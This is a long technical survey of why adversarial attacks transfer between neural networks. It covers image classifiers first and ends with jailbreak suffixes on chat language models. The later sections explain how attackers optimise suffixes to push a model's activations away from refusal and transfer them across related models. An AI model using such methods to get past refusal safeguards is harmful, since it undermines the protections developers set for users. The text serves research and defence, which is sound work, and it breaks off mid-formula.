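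Two models can both be vulnerable even when attacks do not transfer between them. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a linear model and a quadratic model, which multiplies pairs of pixels. On ordinary 3s and 7s, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two. The researchers then changed two central pixels in every image to have opposite signs in 3s and equal signs in 7s, so the product of the two pixels identified the digit perfectly. The quadratic model learned to use this product. The linear model could not represent it, so it kept using the digit's shape. Both models were still easy to fool, but an attack on one had no effect on the other.

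Perpendicular gradients protect the target from steps designed for the source alone, but inputs that fool both models still exist nearby. An attacker who knew both models could find one by combining the perturbations that fool each one. For the linear models with weights (3, 4) and (4, −3), for example, a step of length 0.566 in the direction −(7, 1) flips both answers.

### Features that people don't see

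Two copies of one architecture can represent the same features, and Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training largely leads them to use the same ones. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is clearly positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker changes each input, within the budget, to make y · f(x) as low as possible. Useful features that fail this second condition are non-robust. They help classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse them with changes that people barely notice.

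To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They slightly altered an image of a dog, for example, until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled the altered image "cat". They did this for every image and trained a new network on the result. If adversarial perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

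The new network classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the new labels were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. In a stricter version, every class received a fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled as cats. The visible content of the images then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network still reached 43.7%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, it reached 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed wrong labels.

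Attacks may transfer because separately trained networks tend to learn the same non-robust features when those features predict the label. A perturbation that reverses such a feature will affect every network that uses it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. Five architectures are a small sample, but a separate result by Preetum Nakkiran supports the same conclusion. Nakkiran designed perturbations not to transfer, and a network could not learn a good classifier from them. These perturbations also show that some adversarial examples don't rely on useful features, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.

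*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that non-robust features are useful only within one type of training. Features that help a network trained on labels may not help one trained, for example, to recognise different views of the same image, and attacks hardly transfer between the two. If so, the features depend on the training objective as well as the data. This limits the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, but two copies trained with the same objective should still share most of their non-robust features.

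Copies of a model respond to pixels in similar ways, but their internal layers can differ. Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. They optimised a single perturbation to make one copy, the source, give 20 images of one class a chosen wrong label. Perturbations added to the images fooled the other copies about as often as the source, or slightly less often. Perturbations optimised for a hidden layer's activations worked on the source but rarely on other copies. Two networks can compute the same function even when one's internal representation is a rotated version of the other's, so the same direction in a hidden layer may mean something different in each copy.

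### Copies that make different mistakes

If two copies used the same features in the same way, an attack would give both the same wrong label. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested this with pairs that included copies of one architecture trained from the same or different initial weights. When an attack fooled the target, the target usually gave the same wrong label as the source. But even copies with the same initial weights, which differed only in the order of their training data and other training randomness, sometimes made different mistakes. On STL-10, a ten-class photograph dataset, about 20% of the one-step targeted attacks that fooled the source led such a copy to a different wrong label. Larger budgets increased the share of identical mistakes but did not reduce the share of different ones.

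Waseda and colleagues suggest that the copies learn overlapping sets of non-robust features but weight them differently. An altered picture of a cat might contain weak patterns typical of dogs and others typical of frogs, so that one copy classifies it as a dog and the other as a frog. To test this, they extended the relabelling experiment by taking two ResNet-18 copies with the same initial weights and searching for perturbations that made each copy predict a separately chosen random class. They then trained new networks on the altered CIFAR-10 images, using either the first copy's label or the second's. New ResNet-18 networks reached 50% accuracy on ordinary images with the first set of labels and 59% with the second, so the same altered images contained useful patterns for both labels.

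The results were less clear when the two attacked models were a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. A new ResNet-18 trained on the labels for VGG-16 reached only 10.2%, no better than chance. A VGG-16 with batch normalisation reached 71% on the same data, so the patterns were there, but the new ResNet-18 failed to learn them.

According to the *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* supplement, the search for these images made both ResNet-18 copies predict the separate classes chosen for them in 92% of cases. An attacker who knows the weights of both copies can thus usually make them disagree. Ordinary attacks still transfer because they tend to exploit what the copies have in common, even though many other perturbations would make the copies disagree.

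The supplement also gives a linear example linking shared features to gradient alignment. Two models each use the same 1,000 weak features, all of which point towards the correct label. Model A gives them weights that rise from 1 to 1,000, and model B gives them the same weights in reverse order. Both models are over 99% accurate if the features are slightly informative. The cosine between their weights is only about 0.5, so two copies could share every feature and still have only moderately aligned gradients. Suppose an attacker reverses the first 500 features, which carry three quarters of B's total weight but only one quarter of A's. B's average score changes sign, while A's falls by half. B is then wrong more than 90% of the time, while A is still right more than 90% of the time.

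Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain the features' fragility differently. A network may store more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. An attacker can then nudge many unrelated features slightly, and their combined interference changes the one that decides the label. In small artificial networks, more overlap increased vulnerability, and training the networks to resist attacks reduced the overlap. On this account, the relabelled images teach a network something because the perturbations combine parts of useful features. Transfer between two copies would then depend on how similarly training arranges their overlapping features, which fits the results of Stevinson and colleagues on very small networks.

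### Where the linear argument breaks down

The first-order account uses the gradients at the original image, but gradients change as the image moves. If the target's gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the linear estimate of the rise in loss over a step of length ε is wrong by at most βε²/2. A transferred step is therefore certain to raise the target's loss only if ε is smaller than 2R‖gₜ‖/β. For longer steps, curvature can cancel the effect of good alignment or make up for poor alignment. Attacks with many steps also follow the source's gradient at points away from the original image, where its alignment with the target's may be quite different.

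*TRS* (2021) shows why perpendicular gradients do not rule out transfer. Two decision boundaries can zigzag so finely that they are perpendicular almost everywhere yet still run extremely close together. A perturbation that goes well past one boundary will then usually cross the other too. Perpendicular gradients reliably prevent transfer only if both models are also smooth (small β).

The paper also proves a lower bound on the probability of transfer, roughly of the form C − k√(1 − R_min), where R_min is the lowest alignment at any input. A single badly aligned input therefore weakens the guarantee for all inputs. The bound is also very loose. For two identical networks, R_min is 1 and the second term vanishes, but C is then at most zero under the paper's definitions, so the bound doesn't guarantee that an attack on a network works on an exact copy of it. The bound indicates how transfer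 depends on alignment and smoothness, but it can't predict a transfer rate.

For untargeted attacks there is also an upper bound, which *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) restates and extends to models with different gradient sizes and smoothness:

Pr[transfer] ≤ (ξₛ + ξₜ) / ( ℓ_min − εB · (1 + √((1 + R_max)/2)) − βε² )

Here ξₛ and ξₜ are the average losses of the two models on ordinary inputs, B is the largest gradient size, R_max is the highest alignment at any input, and ℓ_min is a minimum value of the loss. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive, which requires a small budget. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, which is the best alignment a single step can have with both. It equals 1 for identical gradients and is still 0.71 for perpendicular ones. Suppose ℓ_min is 1.5, εB is 0.5, both average losses are 0.1 and β is zero. Going from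 identical to perpendicular gradients then lowers the bound only from 40% to 31%.

Both bounds assume that β is finite. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative. The gradient jumps where such a unit switches on, so the bounds hold at best approximately for these networks.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) constructs a learning task for which, at certain computing budgets, there is neither an effective defence nor an attack that transfers. The task is artificial, like the example with the two altered pixels, but it proves that attacks do not necessarily transfer between vulnerable models.

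*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) treats the source and target models as random draws from two distributions. Its bound on the gap between an attack's performance on the two distributions depends mainly on how much their average losses on altered inputs differ. For copies from the same training recipe, the distributions are identical, so this difference is zero. An input optimised on only a few copies may still exploit weaknesses that other copies don't have.

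## What raises and lowers the transfer rate

An adversarial perturbation may work less well on an unseen copy of a network with different weights because of overfitting. The attacker adjusts the perturbation to fit a limited set of weights, and part of that fit is to chance features that the new weights may not share. Networks overfit in the same way when they are trained on a limited set of examples, and may then do worse on new ones.

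An attack that fools its source model more often can transfer less well. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* benchmarks attacks made on a ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. A plain many-step attack fooled the ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, but fooled three other convolutional networks only 18% to 37% of the time. The single-step FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 only 49% of the time, but fooled the other three 33% to 55% of the time.

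Attackers have used versions of the usual remedies for overfitting, more data and added noise, to raise the transfer rate. Defenders can try to lower it by training copies that share as few weaknesses as possible.

### Several source models

Suppose an attacker has K source models with weights θ₁ to θ_K. The usual approach is to look for the perturbation δ that maximises their average loss:

(1/K) · Σₖ L(θₖ, x + δ, y)

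A stricter approach considers the worst case for the attacker and maximises the smallest of the K losses:

minₖ L(θₖ, x + δ, y)

The average and worst-case objectives can favour different perturbations. The usual loss for classifiers is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label, so it has no upper limit. Suppose one perturbation produces losses of 10, 0.1 and 0.1 on three copies of a ten-class classifier, and another produces a loss of 3 on each copy. The average objective favours the first perturbation, because its average loss is 3.4 rather than 3. But that perturbation fools only one copy, since a loss of 0.1 means that the correct label still has a probability of about 90%. The worst-case objective favours the second perturbation, which fools all three copies, because the correct label has a probability of only about 5% on each and at least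 one of the other nine labels must have a higher probability.

Under the worst-case objective, one unusually resistant copy can determine the result, and the target may not resemble it. The attacker wants to maximise the probability of fooling a new copy, which neither objective measures directly.

During the search, averaging can also let a network with a steep loss dominate, because its large gradients make up most of the average. The other networks then have little effect on the attack. Ravikumar and colleagues observed this "gradient domination" when they attacked ensembles, which are groups of networks whose outputs are combined to choose a label. Their attack averages only the directions of the gradients, so a steep loss gives a network no extra weight.

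Making adversarial examples on several source models also takes longer than making them on one. In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) tried to compress two sources into one by distillation, which trains a small student network to reproduce the output probabilities of larger teacher networks. The teachers were a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, the student was a ResNet-18, and the target was a GoogLeNet, all for CIFAR-10. PGD examples made on the best student fooled the target 95% of the time, compared with 96% for the two teachers together and 93% and 91% for the teachers individually. Attacking 10,000 images took 33 seconds with the student and 200 seconds with both teachers.

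The time saving comes from the student's small size, so any ResNet-18 would offer it. It is harder to tell whether distillation improved transfer, because the perturbations were large and a single teacher already came close to the maximum transfer rate. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 25 on the 0–255 scale, more than a budget of 16/255 permits. Students did worse when the teachers' probabilities were evened out, a common step in distillation. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that this blurs the decision boundaries that the attack needs to find.

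### Many versions of one model

In their study of the malware classifier, Nasr and colleagues brought the transfer rate close to the success rate of a direct attack by training many substitutes. An attacker can avoid much of that training by randomly altering a single network. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2018) alter networks such as Inception by switching off a small random share of the units throughout the network. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a block's input past the block unchanged, so for these networks they multiply what each connection carries by a random number near 1. The changes lower accuracy by about ten percentage points. The attack uses a different altered version, or "ghost", at each step, so using ten ghosts takes about as much computation as using one ordinary network.

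With a plain many-step attack, adversarial inputs made on one ghost of a ResNet-50 (an altered copy of the network) fooled other networks 8% of the time on average, compared with 16% for inputs made on the intact ResNet-50. Using ten ghosts in turn raised the rate to 23%.

Li and colleagues also compared ghosts with real copies, meaning ResNet-50 networks trained separately:

| Source | Average success over nine networks |
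|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 25.5% |
| Three ghosts of one ResNet-50 | 28.9% |
| Three separately trained ResNet-50s | 33.6% |
| Thirty ghosts of one ResNet-50 | 38.3% |
| Thirty ghosts of three ResNet-50s | 41.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the number of networks matters more than whether they were trained independently. One independently trained network clearly helped transfer more than one ghost did, but ghosts take almost no computation to make. Independent training still added about three points when the number of ghosts was the same.

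These averages include the first ResNet-50 itself, and none of the other eight networks was a ResNet-50. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *LGV*, tested transfer to a separately trained copy. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs with the small budget of 4/255, using only images that every target classified correctly beforehand:

| Source | Success on another ResNet-50 | Success on Inception v3 |
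|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 45.3% | 5.3% |
| The same, with random noise in its weights | 60.6% | 6.6% |
| Ghost Networks | 63.9% | 6.8% |
| Random resizing of the image, with momentum | 81.2% | 19.4% |
| LGV | 95.4% | 25.3% |

(Momentum means that each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps.)

LGV (Large Geometric Vicinity) continues training a trained network for a few epochs at a high, constant learning rate, so the weights keep moving instead of settling. It saves the weights at regular intervals, 40 times in this experiment, and the attack uses one saved set at each step. More than half of the plain attacks failed on the other ResNet-50, but fewer than one in twenty LGV attacks did. The gain on Inception v3 was much smaller in absolute terms, so knowing the architecture remained a large advantage.

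### Attacks optimised over faulty copies

Adding random noise to a network's weights is fault injection. Hardware researchers make the same change to imitate weight drift. Ghost Networks corrupts the activations instead, and a switched-off unit behaves like one whose output is stuck at zero. An attacker who uses these methods is therefore optimising an input to work across a distribution of faulty copies. In the notation of the first section, the attacker raises p(x′) with D set to random faults, and p(x′) also rises when D is set to "train again from a fresh start".

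The noise helps only when it is added to the weights. Gubri and colleagues also tried adding random noise directly to the gradients during the attack, and it never improved transfer at any of the many strengths they tested. Noise in the weights changes the gradient mainly in ways that reflect how the network's answers depend on its weights, and a separately trained copy probably differs in some of the same ways. Only a narrow range of weight noise sizes helped. At the best size, the noisy networks together were as accurate as the original, at about 76%, so these faults hardly affected ordinary images.

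Adversarial inputs transfer better when they are built with the weights that LGV collects than with randomly perturbed weights, which only crudely imitate retraining. Gubri and colleagues averaged the LGV weights and added random noise to the average. This gave a transfer rate of 90.2% on the other ResNet-50, compared with 95.4% for the weights LGV had visited. They also took the deviations from the average that LGV had found for one network and added them to the average for another, independently trained network. Across the eight targets, these deviations beat random noise by 8.6 percentage points on average. Some of the directions in which further training moves the weights are therefore useful for more than one trained copy.

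Test designers also optimise inputs over many injected faults, though with the opposite aim if their test compares labels.

### Broad peaks and narrow peaks

Gubri and colleagues attribute much of LGV's success to the shape of the loss. They suggest that the target's loss, plotted over possible images, looks like the source's with the peaks slightly shifted. An attack that climbs a narrow peak on the source may therefore just miss the corresponding peak on the target.

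An adversarial image at a broad peak of the source model's loss can transfer better than one at a higher but narrower peak. Near the top of a peak of height h, the loss at distance d is roughly h − c·d²/2, where c is the curvature. Suppose the source has a narrow peak with h = 10 and c = 8, and a broad one with h = 6 and c = 1. An attack on the source should end at the narrow peak, because it is higher. If the target has the same peaks shifted by 1.5 units, its loss is 10 − 9 = 1 for the image at the top of the source's narrow peak and about 4.9 for the image at the top of the broad one.

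LGV leads to flatter regions of weight space. When the researchers moved the weights a distance of 100 in random directions, the ordinary network's loss rose by 6.67 on average, while the loss with the averaged LGV weights rose by only 0.40. When they plotted the loss over images rather than weights, the LGV attacks were on broad peaks and the ordinary attacks were on narrow ones. The other ResNet-50's loss contours had the same shape as those of the LGV networks, but were shifted.

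LGV also needs the variety among its 40 sets of weights. Flatness can't be the whole explanation, because each network on its own was flatter than the original but a worse source of transferable adversarial inputs.

### Which gains survive a fair comparison

New attack methods usually come with tests in which they beat older ones, but the tests differ in their targets, budgets and baselines. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* reviews more than a hundred methods and reruns many of them under common settings, with 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. The 13 targets are four convolutional networks, four transformer-based ones and five defences. The ensemble attacks optimise on all four convolutional networks, so the second column below leaves those out:

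| Ensemble method | Average over all 13 targets | Average over the nine targets that were not sources |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each network | 66.8% | 52.2% |
| AdaEA: weights adapt during the attack | 67.1% | 52.6% |
| SVRE: corrects for differences between gradients | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| SMER: learned weights | 65.3% | 51.7% |
| CWA: seeks flat peaks common to the networks | 59.7% | 43.2% |
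| MBA: samples many versions of a source | 74.1% | 63.0% |

These figures do not support the review's conclusion that adaptive weighting and gradient corrections beat a simple average. AdaEA beat the average by less than half a point, and the other three such methods did worse. The only clear improvement came from MBA (More Bayesian Attack), which trains a source model a little further to estimate a distribution of plausible weights, then attacks several networks drawn from that distribution. Its result supports the idea of optimising over many versions of a model.

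MBA's advantage over the equal-weight ensemble was even greater for targeted attacks. The ensemble produced the attacker's chosen label less than 1% of the time on each of the four transformer-based networks, although it succeeded about 99% of the time on three of its four source models. MBA produced the chosen label on the transformers between 15% and 69% of the time.

Ghost Networks and LGV have lower averages in the same comparison, 43.9% and 58.8%, but they seem to have used only one source model. Ghost Networks fooled Inception v3 only 52% of the time, for example, while the equal-weight attack, which had Inception v3 among its sources, fooled it 99.5% of the time. A fairer baseline is the review's standard momentum attack on a single ResNet-50, which averaged 38.3%. LGV improves on that by about 20 points and Ghost Networks by less than six.

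Many other single-source methods failed to beat older ones. Variance tuning, which uses gradients at nearby images to steady each step, averaged 52.7%, and several later gradient-based attacks did worse. The best gradient-based method, at 77.5%, searches for flat regions of the loss, which supports the argument about broad peaks. The OPS attack reached 91.2% by combining many transformations of the image with random perturbations. Some of these gains come from extra computation, since the strongest methods often calculate many gradients per step. The gains were also measured with a loose limit on perturbation size and with any wrong label counted as success. Wang and colleagues found that OPS transferred far less often when they tightened the limit or required a specific wrong label.

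### Training copies to have different weaknesses

A defender who controls the training of several copies can try to lower transfer between them. The first-order account suggests penalising gradient alignment.

Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, tested this on pairs of small convolutional networks for MNIST. They trained both networks of a pair together, alternating between two kinds of update. One lowered the ordinary classification loss. The other changed the cosine between the networks' gradients, where each gradient shows how the probability of the correct label depends on the pixels. To make the gradients perpendicular, they minimised the squared cosine. To make them point in opposite directions, they minimised the cosine itself. They trained 20 pairs per setting and attacked them with many small steps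 and a deliberately very large budget:

| Training | Average cosine | Transfer in each direction | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.21 | 27% and 31% | 99.1% and 99.2% |
| Perpendicular gradients | 0.00 | 12% and 13% | 98.9% and 99.0% |
| Opposite gradients | −0.91 | 44% and 49% | 98.1% and 98.0% |

(The cosines and accuracies come from five pairs per setting.)

Training the gradients to be perpendicular more than halved the transfer rate and lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. Training them to be parallel instead raised the rate to between 72% and 74%. Both results fit the first-order account and show that gradient alignment causally affects transfer.

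The results for opposite gradients contradict the account, which predicts almost no transfer. Transfer was instead higher than with no penalty. It also rose with a high-confidence version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, from under 5% to between 46% and 49%. Adam and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the gradients were not exactly opposite, and an attack that begins by increasing the target's confidence may pass the point where confidence peaks and then lower it.

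The second reason explains why low alignment is not enough to prevent transfer unless the loss is also smooth. Suppose that moving a distance t in the attack's direction changes the target's loss by −t + β·t²/2, where β is the curvature. The loss falls at first because the two models' gradients are opposite. If β is 1, the loss stops falling at t = 1, returns to its starting value at t = 2, and is 4 above that value at t = 4. If β is 0.25, the loss at t = 4 is 2 below its starting value. The penalty controls the gradients only at the original images, and a long attack ends far from them.

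*TRS* therefore adds smoothness to the training objective. For N networks F₁ to F_N, it minimises

(1/N) · Σᵢ L(Fᵢ) + (2 / (N(N − 1))) · Σ L_TRS(Fᵢ, Fⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of networks, and the factor in front turns it into an average. L(Fᵢ) is the ordinary classification loss. L_TRS penalises both aligned gradients and a lack of smoothness, and has a separate weight for each. A defender chooses these weights to balance resistance to transfer against accuracy on ordinary images. Smoothness also makes each network harder to attack directly, because it limits how fast a small perturbation can raise the loss.

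Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, argue that penalties on the cosine between gradients don't do enough to separate the networks' weaknesses. Their method works on the features that the networks use. It takes two training images, say a cat and a dog, and alters the cat slightly until one of network A's hidden layers responds to it much as it does to the dog. People still see a cat, but A now tends to see a dog. The method then trains network B to label the altered picture "cat". Each network in the ensemble learns from pictures altered to mislead the others, so the objective for network i is

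minimise the average of Σ L(Fᵢ, x′ⱼ, y_s), summed over every other network j

where x′ⱼ is the picture altered to mislead network j, and y_s is the label of what it visibly shows.

In Yang and colleagues' ensemble method, no network trains on attacks against itself, so each can keep using non-robust features as long as they differ from the others' features. They expected this to preserve accuracy, because such features help classify ordinary images. In tests with ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, they report that the method nearly eliminated transfer between members of the ensemble without a significant loss of accuracy. Adding more networks made the ensemble more resistant to attacks from outside. This is good evidence that networks with the same architecture do not have to share weaknesses, although ordinary training does nothing to make their weaknesses differ.

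Low transfer between copies can help detect attacks even if each copy remains easy to fool. Adam and colleagues propose replacing a model with two such copies and flagging any input on which they disagree strongly. An attacker then needs a perturbation that fools both at once. If the copies' gradients are perpendicular, this takes only about twice the perturbation budget needed to fool one copy. If the gradients are exactly opposite and equal in size, no single small step can fool both, because any combination of the gradients that raises one copy's loss lowers the other's. The measured transfer rates suggest that this protection fails against multi-step attacks.

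### A good source can be a hard target

Adam and colleagues also trained networks with the same architecture and starting weights to have gradients of different sizes. When the sizes were 0.1 and 0.5, attacks transferred about 82% of the time in both directions. When they were 0.1 and 7, attacks transferred 77% of the time from the network with small gradients to the other, but only 14% of the time in reverse. The network with small gradients was a good source of attacks and a hard target for them, like the strongly regularised models that Demontis and colleagues tested.

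Adversarial training can produce a similar combination. It replaces each training image with a version that an attack has altered to raise the current network's loss, so the network learns to resist such changes. In December 2025, Awad and colleagues published a study for which they had trained 36 architectures in this way. They ran the transfer test described earlier with both a standard and an adversarially trained version of each source and target. These are the targets' average accuracies:

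| Target | No attack | Attack from standard sources | Attack from adversarially trained sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Attacks from adversarially trained source networks did more damage to both standard and adversarially trained targets than attacks from standard sources. Adversarially trained targets kept three quarters of their normal accuracy against attacks from standard sources, while standard targets kept well under half. Against attacks from adversarially trained sources, the adversarially trained targets kept only a fifth and did worse than standard targets. A model can therefore look robust to transferred attacks simply because the tester used only standard sources.

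Awad and colleagues think the cause is a change in which features the networks use. They mapped which pixels most influenced the networks' answers. For a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Many networks should depend on the main parts of an object, so a perturbation that disrupts those parts should transfer widely. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the maps cover only a few images.

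The adversarial training also used a much smaller perturbation budget (2/255) than the transferred attacks (16/255). Direct attacks with a budget of 5/255 reduced the accuracy of most of these networks to 12% or less. Networks trained against larger perturbations might resist transferred attacks better.

None of the pairs had exactly the same architecture, but in pairs from the same family, the advantage of adversarially trained sources often disappeared. Attacks from a standard DenseNet121 reduced a standard DenseNet201 to 8.5% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for attacks from an adversarially trained DenseNet121. The standard source was also better within the EfficientNet and vision transformer families, but not within the MobileNet family. An attacker who knows the target's architecture and that it was trained in the standard way would therefore probably do best with a standard model of the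 same architecture.

When the target model had adversarial training, matching its training mattered more than matching its architecture. Attacks made on the standard DenseNet121 left the adversarially trained DenseNet201 with 46.6% accuracy. Attacks made on an adversarially trained transformer, which has a completely different design, lowered the DenseNet201's accuracy to 25.1%, and attacks made on the adversarially trained DenseNet121 lowered it to 6.9%.

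## Language models and models that read images

A chat model such as ChatGPT reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can raise a pixel value by 4/255, but can only keep a token or replace it with another one. Attacks on text therefore have no small perturbation budget ε, and attackers usually limit the number of added tokens instead. The gradient is also less accurate for text because it estimates the effect of a small step, and replacing a token is a large one. The attacker therefore has to try candidate replacements and keep those that help.

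Attacks on chat models also have a different goal, which is to get harmful answers from models that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests. An input that does this is called a jailbreak. An adversarial suffix is a short string of tokens, usually meaningless to people, that an attacker adds to a request for this purpose. Attackers typically search for a suffix that makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing to the request, assuming the rest of the answer will follow. This can still fail, because the model may agree at first and then refuse or produce nonsense.

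Researchers usually have another language model judge whether the whole answer is harmful, because there is no correct label y to compare it against. The judge's errors can distort a transfer rate. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges on 500 answers, 100 of which were gibberish. WildGuard, a model built to detect jailbreaks, labelled 71 of the gibberish answers harmful. Suffixes often produce gibberish, so using this judge without first filtering it out would overstate their success.

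### The 2023 claim and its replications

Interest in adversarial suffixes grew after *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported suffixes that were universal (one suffix worked on many different requests) and transferred to other models. The researchers optimised the suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on closed models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives their success rates as over 85% on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude-1, all now several generations old.

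Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the attack with three of the original source-model combinations and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix increased the share of harmful answers, because some models answer harmful requests without one. The suffixes transferred inconsistently. Some worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B.

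Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They caution that the companies may have patched their models in the meantime. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so the success on GPT-3.5 may be partly due to shared training data, and suffixes made on Vicuna may not work as well on models whose outputs it was not trained on.

The resistant open models had also all learned from judgements of which answers are better, rather than only from example answers. Models that had learned only from examples often refused plain harmful requests, but most were much easier to jailbreak with a suffix.

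Suffixes also failed to transfer between Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat, in either direction. This is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems, because the attack barely worked on the models the suffixes were optimised on. Suffixes optimised on the 13B model raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. Of three suffixes optimised on both models together, two produced no harmful answers from either.

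### Which suffixes carry over

The result of a suffix search depends heavily on its random start. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) therefore ran the search from 100 random starts for each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes for each of four models: Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B.

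Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. Ball and colleagues describe this as better transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. A suffix that overcomes strong refusal training may overcome weaker training more easily. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with its own suffixes, so some of the asymmetry is probably due to Qwen's weakness as a target rather than Llama's quality as a source. The same two factors affected the results for the image classifiers that were good sources and hard targets.

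To find out what makes a suffix succeed, Ball and colleagues looked at the models' activations, the numbers that pass between layers. They subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. The result, v, is called the refusal direction, because earlier work found that adding it makes a model refuse and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. If a is the activation for a request and a′ the activation for the same request with a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

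push = (a − a′) · v

Push was the strongest predictor overall. In an analysis of push alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and 35 on Llama 2, with the other models in between. Similarity of meaning between the original request and the new one mattered much less, multiplying the odds by at most 1.9 and explaining less than 5% of the variance.

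Changing the search to favour a larger push raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but favouring it too strongly lowered the rate. This supports the idea that push has a causal effect on success, though the effect was small in this test.

Most of this evidence concerns new requests to the same model. Each of those analyses used 990,000 request-suffix pairs, while the analyses between models used 9,900 per direction. Push also predicted which suffixes would carry over from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, no measurement was a significant predictor, probably because so few attacks succeeded.

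### Parents, siblings and namesakes

Papers on language models often use "same family" and "same architecture" loosely. The terms can describe a model and a fine-tuned version of it, or two models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained weights. They can also describe models that share only a name and a general design, such as the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, which differ in size and so cannot share weights.

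Wertheizer and colleagues provide data for comparing these cases. They made a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests on each of 19 models, then tried the suffixes on the other models. One of the sources was an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. The table compares its success on five relatives with the average success of the 12 sources outside the Mistral family:

| Target | Suffixes from Mistral-7B | Average for 12 unrelated sources |
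|---|---|---|
| Hermes-2 | 12% | 13% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 56% | 42% |
| Zephyr-7B | 56% | 56% |
| Starling-7B | 58% | 44% |
| NeuralChat-7B | 72% | 74% |

A common ancestor helped the attacker on two of the five targets and made almost no difference on the other three. The choice of target mattered far more. These figures don't subtract the rate of harmful answers without a suffix, and NeuralChat may answer many harmful requests even without one. Not subtracting that rate may also partly explain why Starling looks so vulnerable here and so resistant in the tests by Meade and colleagues, who did subtract it. Meade and colleagues also used a single suffix for many requests, which is a harder task, and the two groups may have tested different versions of Starling.

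Transfer was much stronger between OpenChat-3.5 and Starling, a model fine-tuned from it. Suffixes made on OpenChat succeeded 77% of the time on OpenChat itself and 78% of the time on Starling, and those made on Starling succeeded 73% of the time on OpenChat. Fine-tuning had barely changed how the model represents harmful requests, and it did not protect against these attacks.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern more generally in *One Leak Away*. They made suffixes on several publicly released models and tested them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Suffixes made on a model's own parent transferred significantly better than those made on unrelated models. They could also partly predict, from the parent's activations alone, which of the suffixes that worked on the parent would transfer. A company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the new weights secret may therefore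 still be exposed to attacks prepared on the public version.

None of these experiments compares two language models with the same architecture and training data but different random starts, which was the standard comparison for image classifiers. Pretraining a large language model is expensive, so researchers rarely do it twice for a comparison. The high rates between parent and child models cannot substitute for this test, because those models share most of their training history as well as their architecture.

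### Training a model to resist transferred suffixes

Wertheizer and colleagues suspected that suffixes transfer because models organise harmful requests in similar ways internally. They measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model i, one gives it a set of prompts and builds a table Kᵢ of how similar its activations are for every pair of prompts, after subtracting the averages. CKA then compares the two tables:

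CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √( tr(K₁K₁) · tr(K₂K₂) )

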